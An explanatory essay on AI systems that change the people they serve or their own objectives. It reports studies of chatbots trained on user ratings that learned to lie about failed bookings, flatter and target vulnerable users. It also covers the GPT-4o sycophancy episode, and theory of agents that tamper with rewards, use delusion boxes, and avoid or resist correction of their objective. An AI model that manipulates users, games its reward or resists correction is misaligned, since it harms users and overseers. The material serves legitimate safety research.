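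Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with the objective if θ\* leads to good behaviour, but the formula doesn't specify how to choose θ\*. If the designer chooses natural Bob's preferences, the system does nothing, whatever state Bob starts in, whereas choosing converted Bob's preferences makes the system convert him. The same problem arises in the Writer's Curse, where a designer who decides that Derek's ambitious self is his true self will get an assistant that makes him ambitious and unhappy.

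### Which objectives does real training resemble?

Developers rarely write any of these formulas down, but Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that common training methods come close to them.

They compare recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The designer doesn't have to ask whether the preferences of a user's earlier and later selves can be measured on the same scale, because every click adds the same amount to the total. If Mira clicks twice as often after she has come to love the shouting show, the system's measured success doubles.

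On one interpretation, reward modelling resembles initial reward. A developer first learns a model of what people want, then keeps that model fixed while training an agent against it. What people wanted when the developer collected the data becomes the standard for everything the agent does afterwards.

The third comparison is with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. People read pairs of responses and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on that model. Since people judge each response after reading it, Carroll and colleagues liken the method to final reward. The chatbot can earn a higher score by giving a better answer or by changing how the reader judges it, for instance by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out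 awkward facts.

These comparisons are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They depend on what counts as a step, among other simplifications, and most of the methods were not designed for changing preferences. RLHF appears in their classification twice, under final reward and under myopic reward, which scores one step at a time. It arguably fits under initial reward as well, since it trains against a learned reward model. These objectives can favour different actions. For Derek, initial and myopic reward both favour encouraging him at every step, while final reward favours stopping the encouragement at the last step. The classification alone is therefore not enough to predict what a given chatbot will do.

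The tricks a chatbot can learn also depend on who rates it. In ordinary RLHF, the raters are mostly paid annotators, and the chatbot usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the ratings, the conversation contains information about the rater.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings. Micah Carroll also led the work on DR-MDPs, so the experiment is not an independent test of that theory. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations,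 the team trained the chatbot on the responses with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round.

The conversations covered 28 kinds of scenario and about 128,000 opening situations, in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and some give good ratings to a chatbot that encourages them.
- In *political questions*, users reveal their opinions and reward agreement.
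- In *booking assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a trip, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure.
- In *action advice*, users are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time.

Within a few rounds the chatbot had learned harmful behaviour in all four. It encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. Training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters produced the same kind of harm.

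In those runs every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could get a good rating from them. Williams and colleagues then made the mix of users in the therapy-talk setting more realistic, with as few as 2% gameable. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their worst impulses, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

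Two remedies disappointed the team. Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in booking assistance, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

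Therapy-talk and political questions involve very little change to a person's θ. The users arrive with their wishes and opinions, and the chatbot learns whom to please. Booking assistance comes closer, because the lie changes what the user believes when giving the rating, and θ in the broad sense includes beliefs. Only action advice has the structure of Bob's case. The chatbot persuades a hesitant user to act, the user enjoys the result, and the later ratings go up. Williams and colleagues built that enjoyment into the simulation and call this set-up unrealistic. Their experiment is good evidence that training will find a way to raise ratings by changing what a user believes or wants if one exists, but it can't show how often one exists with real people.

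The conversations also lasted only one or two steps. When the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiments did not involve real users, though the team cites a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

### Training on real users

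In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment when it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April because of this behaviour.

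Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

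Before release, a small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups using different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. That moves some authority from users' ratings at the time to a standard chosen by the company, which is a step towards privileged reward.

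The episode supports the claim that users' ratings can reward the wrong thing. It is much weaker evidence that a system will change people to get better ratings, because people who already liked flattery can also rate it highly. OpenAI also changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early one, and did not report whether anyone's preferences had shifted.

Not all sycophancy comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and a failed attempt to reproduce that finding in OpenAI's models of that kind. But training on feedback can plausibly make sycophancy worse. The same paper describes ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark study that found that 11 models protected the user's self-image far more than human respondents did, and that the datasets developers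 use to teach models preferences reward this behavior.

Meta has published a much longer record of training on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by breadth (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and depth (the amount of use among those who used them). In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

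The main training reward, however, came from annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were, not from clicks. Predictions of what users would do, such as whether they would reply within ten minutes, only helped to select training examples, because Nie and colleagues found the behavioural data noisy. They also trained the model one response at a time, without planning for the rest of the conversation.

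The team's one clear failure came from optimizing too hard against the reward model. The model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep that win rate below 65%. The results about Bob and Derek describe policies that are optimal for their objectives, and a developer who stops optimizing early to protect the product may never reach such a policy.

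The engagement figures don't show whether Meta's characters changed the people who talked to them. A 19.4% rise could mean that the characters became better to talk to, or that people grew more attached to them and would now rate even the old version more highly. A week-long comparison of usage can't distinguish these explanations. Meta could afterwards show both groups the same old conversations and ask how much they liked them. If the groups' ratings differed, the new model would have changed how people judge conversations as well as the conversations they had.

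## What does an agent do when it can rewrite its own objective?

In the examples so far, Bob, Derek and Mira change while the formula that scores the system stays the same. An agent that can edit its own code could also change the formula. It would have to judge such an edit by either its current objective or the new one. These two standards give opposite answers for the chess program that can make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

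### Choosing a move and a successor

Everitt and colleagues model each action as a move in the outside world, such as a chess move, paired with a choice of what will control the agent at the next step. In one version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy, so aₜ = (mₜ, πₜ₊₁), where mₜ is the move. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, so aₜ = (mₜ, uₜ₊₁), and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can remain unchanged by choosing its current policy or utility function.

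In this setting, a policy maps the agent's whole history to its next action, so ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. For example, a program that plays better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout. But a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its later policy without editing any code.

The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The main assumption, *modification-independence*, is that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on which edits it has made. An edit can then affect the outside world only through the agent's later actions, and no utility function penalizes the agent for editing itself. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in omitting such a penalty, because it could also block useful edits, such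 as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future at time t:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function that its action at that step installs. It maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function, so it maximises Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ. But it forecasts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it installs.
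- A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it forecasts each later action from the policy that will actually be in control by then.

Each sum runs from k = t onwards. Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by the original utility function, u₁, because they assume it captures what the designers want.

Suppose the chess program has three moves left and there is no discounting. Under u₁, a careful move is worth 0.6 and a careless one 0.2. With its first move, the program can switch to the function that always returns 1. After switching, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume it plays carelessly.

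| Agent | Forecast if it never switches | Forecast if it switches at once | Choice | Real total by u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.8 | 3 | Switches | As low as 0.6 |
| Ignorant | 1.8 | 1.8 | Either | 1.8 or 1.0 |
| Realistic | 1.8 | 1.0 | Does not switch | 1.8 |

The hedonistic program scores even its first move by the new function, so it can play all three moves carelessly and still score itself 3. The ignorant program plays the first move carefully and expects to play the other two carefully whether or not it switches. If it does switch, it actually earns 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. The realistic program predicts this total and keeps its utility function.

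### The three theorems

The result for hedonistic agents follows from the upper limit on utility, which means no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. A policy that installs the always-1 function at every step reaches this maximum whatever moves it makes, so it is optimal. Everitt and colleagues add that a hedonistic agent that foresaw its own change of behaviour would do the same, because it would also assign the new behaviour maximum utility.

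In the worst case, an agent that rewrites its objective into a trivial one might care only about surviving to keep collecting utility, and people could find it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off.

The hedonistic rule is even more permissive than real-time reward because it would evaluate Bob's first conspiracy theory using the preferences he has after seeing it. The reward for that step would be 100 instead of −100, so converting him would bring a positive reward from the first step.

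Everitt and colleagues compare two policies for the ignorant agent that take the same actions in the world but install different successors at one step. The agent's beliefs and utility function ignore the edit, and it uses its current policy to predict its later actions in both cases. It therefore expects the same future from both policies and values them equally. Because it is indifferent between successors, an optimal ignorant agent may install any of them, including one that performs as badly as possible. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

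According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the initial policy is optimal, every successor the agent installs will also act optimally by u₁. To prove this, suppose the policy now in control is optimal, and consider a successor that would do worse than the original policy after some possible observation. The agent could make the same move but hand control to the original policy instead. This would be at least as good after every observation and strictly better after at least one. Since the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, the expected utility would be strictly higher, so an optimal policy never installs the worse successor. The successor it does install is therefore optimal, and the same argument applies at the next step.

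The realistic agent can still make harmless edits. The chess program could install a utility function that halves every score, because this leaves the ranking of moves unchanged. It could also install a successor that plays badly in positions that will never arise, since the theorem covers only situations the agent's actions lead to.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well by u₁, because it maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors will not depart from this standard, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

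### Earlier arguments for goal preservation

Researchers expected this behaviour before anyone proved the theorem. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to preserve their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions, but he also discussed exceptions that would want to change theirs.

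*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves one version of this argument. Proposition 4 shows that an optimal agent always keeps its current policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to make a strictly better next choice than the optimal agent after some observation. The optimal agent already makes the best choice available, so no such policy exists.

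The third condition matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess program calculates no strict gain from switching utility functions, so Hibbard's rule would make it keep its current one, even though its calculation leaves out the fact that switching would ruin its play. The theorem about realistic agents holds without this rule.

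Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent with a "delusion box", a device that can replace the signals from the environment with any others the agent chooses. A reinforcement learner's reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

They also estimate when the agent would use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, and not using it gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. For a program that averages a reward of 0.6 per move by careful play, this threshold is about 71%.

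Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets its own reward to 0. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its original code, because only that code will keep the reward at 1. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems.

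The theorem about realistic agents does not rule out the delusion box. In the chess example, u₁ equals the reward that the program receives. A realistic program would keep u₁ and could still gain by hacking the chessboard software to report a win. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. In his two worked examples, the agent avoids the box because false observations would make its model less accurate and so lower its utility. But designers must describe in advance what the agent should look for in a model it has not yet learned, and Hibbard does not prove that the method works in general.

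### Foreseeing a correction or ignoring it

A realistic agent protects u₁ even if the designers wrote it incorrectly, so it will resist their attempts to correct u₁. If they planned to teach the agent by updating its utility function over time, it would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for ways to prevent an agent from tampering with its reward function. They distinguish the intended reward function, which rewards the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented one, which is typically a computer program that produces the agent's actual reward. The user can update the implemented function, and the agent may be able to tamper with it. If Θₜ is the implemented function at time t and Sₜ is the state, a standard reinforcement learner maximises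 Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). It can raise this sum by changing Θ.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the agent's direct gain from changing its reward function. At time k, the agent scores all future states by its current reward function, so it maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. An agent using this method may undo its earlier work after its reward function changes, which they call time-inconsistency (TI). The two versions of the method differ in whether the agent plans for this.

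The *TI-considering* version foresees that a different reward function will lead it to act differently later, so it has a reason to keep its present one. This is the same agent as the realistic one. The *TI-ignoring* version plans as if it will make all its later decisions by its present function, although it will use whichever function it has by then. It makes the same kind of forecast as the ignorant agent.

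A small grid world shows how the versions behave. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, which lies on its direct route, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

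A standard reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent walks around the user, leaves the other two squares alone and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the direct route, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The indifference that made the TI-ignoring agent careless is useful here because it lets the user step in. But the agent doesn't seek corrections. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect a correct reward function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the versions depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. This choice may be made by default when the designer picks a learning algorithm.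 They cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

These conclusions depend on conditions that Everitt and colleagues identify with causal influence diagrams, which map what can affect what. For both versions, the reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world, and its scores must depend on states of the world rather than on which reward function the agent has. If other agents could read the reward function, the first condition would fail, and the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the TI-considering agent also requires that the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn from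 the user's reaction.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The guarantee for realistic agents also assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose first choice may fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to ε. They prove that by time t, its expected loss from that point onwards can be as large as

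min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ),

and that in the worst case the loss really does come close to this limit. The cause is discounting. A loss of δ at time t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now can tolerate a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and that ε = 0.1, or 1% of that total. The agent could set up a chain of successors that play perfectly for 44 steps and earn nothing afterwards. Measured from the start, this reduces the total by 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. Measured from step 45, the agent loses everything it could have earned. Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with one that cannot rewrite itself and stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. Measured from step 45, that agent would still lose no more than 0.1.

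If the discount factor reflects how much the designers care about the future, they lose almost nothing from the chain of successors. But they may care about the distant future and use discounting only because long-range planning takes too much computation. In that case, the agent could satisfy its own objective almost perfectly and still fail the designers completely.

The loss does not grow in this way if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. Tětek and colleagues show this for errors in the utility function, in beliefs about the world, and in the discount factor when the agent is too impatient. Such an agent makes no edit that looks harmful given its slightly wrong knowledge, so self-modification adds nothing to the loss. The loss can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility function that is off by at most 0.1 per step can reduce total discounted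 utility by 2 out of a possible 10.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that most agents would do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way. When ε = 0, their result gives a shorter proof of the theorem about realistic agents. (They say that the theorem then holds only with probability 1, but this makes no difference if every observation has a positive probability, as both papers assume.)

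### The agent's objective and the person's preferences

An agent can change the person it serves without changing its own objective. Suppose Mira's app has a fixed objective of maximising the sum of her nightly ratings. Over six evenings, the shouting show earns −3 + 5 × 5 = 22 and the drama series earns 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. A realistic app would never edit its objective, but it would change Mira's tastes because doing so earns a higher total.

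Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering covers some cases of this kind. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes", and they would count this as tampering if the intended task is to serve useful content. Their definition requires an intended reward function that the implemented one should match, which in the grid world is the function that rewards diamonds. A DR-MDP does not specify which of the person's reward functions is the intended one.

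Designers could instead make the app's reward function a copy of Mira's tastes that updates as they change, and have the app evaluate future outcomes with the current version. If the app predicted that new tastes would change its later recommendations, it could keep its current reward function only by preventing Mira's tastes from changing, which is a form of reward lock-in. The TI-ignoring version would not have this reason to prevent the change.

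But a person's preferences do not meet the conditions for that version's indifference. A number in a computer's memory may have no direct effect on the rest of the world, whereas Mira's tastes affect whether she opens the app. This can give the agent a reason to interfere. In Charlie's case, an assistant that judges every day by his present preferences, and ignores how its own objective will change, still gains by making him anxious about dehydration, because the anxiety gets him to drink as much as he currently wants to.

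## Does planning less far ahead remove the incentive to influence?

Over six evenings, Mira's app earns 22 by converting her to the shouting show and 21 by staying with the drama series. Over five evenings both plans earn 17, and over four, staying with the series earns 13 and converting her earns 12. An app that counted only the next four evenings would therefore leave her tastes alone, and its designers would not have to decide whether her original tastes or her changed ones are right.

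Researchers have disagreed about this remedy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike favoured *myopic* learners, which consider only the current step's reward, because they gain nothing by changing their future inputs (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, 2020). Others described one-step problems that still reward influence, or kinds of influence that no longer benefit the agent when it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the planning horizon.

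### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If training episodes last ten steps, an agent can't discover a plan that takes twenty, whether the plan is to teach someone a difficult concept or to manipulate them. Shorter plans remain available when the horizon is lengthened.

A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile because changing someone may earn less reward at first than leaving them alone, and the agent needs enough remaining steps to make up the difference. This is why, under real-time reward, converting Bob is the better choice only when the horizon is at least three steps.

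A shorter horizon can also create an incentive to influence. Some influence raises reward now and lowers it later, and an agent with a short horizon ignores the later loss. A longer horizon can make such influence suboptimal, provided that the harm eventually lowers the reward.

### When influence wins in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove that in what they call *2-reward* DR-MDPs, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal under real-time reward. In these problems, the person starts at θ_old and can reach only one other value, θ_new. All transitions are deterministic, reaching θ_new requires a particular influence action, and the person cannot return to θ_old.

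The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts from state s and reward parameter θ, the average real-time reward is

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT(first h steps).

Let s′ be the state just after the influence action, and let π° stand for any policy that never brings about θ_new. Theorem 1 applies to finite 2-reward DR-MDPs in which some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max_π° r̄(π°, s₀, θ_old) > ε

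for some positive ε. In every such process, all policies that are optimal for real-time reward influence the person once the horizon is long enough.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues build a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and then follows π. In a finite deterministic process, a fixed policy eventually goes round in a cycle, so its average reward settles down. The route to the influence action takes a fixed number of steps. Whatever those steps cost, the cost divided by h shrinks to zero as h grows, so the new policy has the same long-run average as π. Its lead in total reward over any policy without influence therefore eventually exceeds εh, and no policy that leaves θ alone can be optimal. (The printed proof assumes that there are finitely many policies without influence, which is false if policies can depend on the time left. The result still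 holds, because any long run consists of repeated cycles and a short remainder, and no cycle available without influence beats the best average.)

Mira's app satisfies the condition if nothing restores her old tastes. The shouting show averages 5 an evening after she changes, and the best average without changing her is 4. The size of her initial objection affects only how long the horizon must be for converting her to be optimal. If she scored the first show at −3,000 instead of −3, converting her would still be optimal for any horizon of at least 3,003 evenings, a little over eight years.

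The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural self whenever the system does nothing, although with a long horizon the system also does better by converting him. The theorem also assumes that the two selves' scores are on a common scale. If Mira's new self scored the show at 3 instead of 5, the app would have no incentive to convert her, however far ahead it planned.

### Influence that pays only for a while

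The long-run average can also favour leaving the person alone even when some intermediate horizons favour influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent chooses an action at the first step and must repeat it from then on. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. The influence action earns −10 on each of the first two steps, because the person's θ changes only after the second. Under the new θ, the action earns 11 − t, where t counts steps from zero, so the rewards start at 9 and keep falling by 1 per step.

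From a horizon of two onwards, influence earns a total of

−20 + Σ (11 − t), summed from t = 2 to H − 1, which equals −½H² + 11½H − 41.

Doing nothing earns H. The ranking changes twice.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Status of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible, since θ has no time to change |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Possible but suboptimal |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Possible but suboptimal |
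| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Suboptimal again, and at every longer horizon |

(A summary table in the paper gives the later rewards as 10 − t, but the worked calculation uses 11 − t, which produces these boundaries.)

A designer whose system has a horizon of ten could remove this influence by cutting the horizon to five or raising it to sixteen. But finding those numbers requires knowing how the person's θ changes and how each self scores every step. A second kind of influence may occur over a different range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to discourage misleading headlines, but the longer horizon also gives it time to learn how to make people addicted.

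Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the better option keeps alternating as the horizon grows. Influence earns 1 at every step, while doing nothing earns a small positive amount, less than 1, and then 2, 0, 2, 0 indefinitely. Influence earns more in total at every odd horizon, and doing nothing earns more at every even one. Both options have a long-run average of 1 per step, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. In real cases, they expect the incentive for a particular influence to appear or disappear at most three times as the horizon grows.

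### Myopic reward and clickbait

The shortest possible horizon gives *myopic reward*. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

E[R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

and ignores everything afterwards. If Bob is his natural self, a myopic system does nothing, because 10 is better than −100. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him another theory and keeps him there.

Clickbait is the main example Carroll and colleagues give of influence that is optimal at a horizon of one. A misleading headline earns more reward than an honest news story from a reader who trusts the site, but it leaves the reader disillusioned. News is the inaction baseline in this example, so disillusioning the reader counts as influence.

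In an invented example, a trusting reader scores news at 2 and clickbait at 3, while a disillusioned reader scores them at 0 and −1. Clickbait destroys trust, and a news story restores it. A myopic site shows whatever scores higher on the current visit, so with a reader who starts out trusting, it alternates between clickbait and news. Over ten visits this earns 15, whereas showing only news earns 20. A site planning for all ten visits would show news nine times and clickbait on the last visit, earning 21.

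Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test of the idea was successful.

Myopia can also leave an agent indifferent to harm. Charlie's water intake changes only after the assistant has acted, so with a horizon of one, every action earns the same reward, whether it makes him extremely anxious about dehydration or leaves him alone. The assistant has no influence incentive in the strict sense, but its objective doesn't discourage harmful influence.

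A myopic recommender may also perform much worse when its users can leave. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. The two types like one category of content with probabilities 0.79 and 0.81, and a second category with probabilities 0.95 and 0.1. A user stays until the first recommendation they dislike. The myopic policy always recommends the first, broadly popular category and averages 4.01 successful recommendations per user. Always recommending the second category averages 9.55, and the paper proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

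The better policy in that example loses half its users almost immediately. Users of the first type accept 19 recommendations on average, and users of the second type accept about 0.11. No user's preferences change, but the longer horizon gives the recommender a reason to change which users it has.

### Episode length and planning depth

"A horizon of ten" can mean that the interaction ends after ten steps, or that it continues indefinitely while the agent always looks ten steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues mostly use the first meaning, *episode length*, under which the best action can depend on the time left. For example, the clickbait site misleads its reader on the last visit because no later visit counts.

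Under the *planning depth* meaning, the agent makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first action. A site that looks two visits ahead always shows news to a trusting reader. Its plan may put clickbait on the second visit, but it makes a new plan before that visit, and the new plan also starts with news. A site with a planning depth of one shows the same reader clickbait.

The distinction also changes how an assistant that optimises initial reward treats Derek, the would-be poet. If it plans once for the whole episode, it never stops encouraging him. If it replans at each step and treats his current θ as the initial one, it stops once he dislikes being a poet. Carroll and colleagues point out that the replanning assistant is essentially the agent that optimises its current reward function without foreseeing that the function will change.

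### How greedy retraining can learn to plan

A system can choose one recommendation at a time and still have a long effective horizon. In 2016, YouTube's recommender greedily chose videos by how much watch time they would lead to over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that a company that keeps retraining such a system is effectively doing reinforcement learning.

The argument uses a model, Q̂(s, a), that predicts the long-term metric if the system shows item a to a user in situation s. The company deploys a policy that always picks the item with the highest prediction, collects data on what happens, retrains the model on that data, and repeats. These are the steps of *policy iteration*, a standard method for solving MDPs. Retraining estimates how much each action is worth under the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate improves the policy. If the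 estimates are accurate enough, repeating these steps leads to the policy that is best for the long-term metric.

In Mira's app, for example, suppose the metric is the total rating over six evenings, and the company starts with a policy that recommends only the series. A few viewers have also seen the shouting show by chance. If a new viewer sees it on the first evening and then gets only the series, her total is −3, because she now rates episodes of the series at 0. So the model keeps recommending the series to new viewers. But it also learns that people who already like the show rate it highly, and the next policy gives them more of it. Under that policy, showing it to a new viewer leads to a total of 22, compared with 21 from the series. After the next round of retraining, the app converts new viewers on their first evening, even though each version only picked the item with the best predicted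 total.

Carroll and colleagues believed that nobody had published this argument explicitly. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) had come close to making it. It describes choosing an item by its expected effect on a user's long-term engagement as one policy-iteration update, and notes that repeated updates would in theory produce the optimal policy, although its experiment made only one.

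Other developers have deliberately combined short planning with long-term metrics. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first estimates how users behave over longer periods, such as how many sessions they start in a month. It then adds a bonus at the end of each short training episode to account for the policy's effect on that behaviour. The length of the episodes is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the system's incentives reach.

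The equivalence with policy iteration is exact only under favourable conditions. Long-term value is hard to estimate well, users change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and real systems filter and reorder items after the model has scored them. The estimates also need data about alternatives. If nobody had ever seen the shouting show, Mira's app couldn't have learned how it affects people. A separate question is whether repeated retraining converges when each policy changes the audience.

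Even without retraining on long-term metrics, training a system one step at a time may not make it choose one step at a time. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which concerns how the trained system makes decisions. The training method controls which outcomes earn reward, but the system could still learn other aims.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

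Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer training procedure can undo a learner's myopia. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a recommender changing its users. An incentive to cause this shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, even when causing the shift would improve performance. They wanted to hide incentives because they didn't want to prevent changes that people would make anyway, for example after hearing a good argument.

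In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating yields 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, yet a truly myopic agent should defect because the benefit of cooperating comes later. In a second test, a learner predicts two random numbers whose average is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one makes that prediction worse but makes the other number easier to predict next time.

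Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, although each one still trained on immediate reward. Population-based training selected the learners that had benefited from giving up immediate reward earlier.

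The outer procedure produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is therefore receiving the benefit. Their results for Q-learning with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) and no outer procedure support this explanation. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, so setting the discount factor to zero was not enough to make it behave myopically. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it mostly compared the reward of 0 from repeated cooperation with the reward of −0.5 from repeated defection.

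The team also simulated a news recommender. Showing a type of article always increased a user's interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made both the audience and its interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of only one type of user. The simulation guaranteed some drift, so the important result is the comparison between training methods. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those that used population-based training caused more change than others at the same accuracy, but at low accuracy they caused less.

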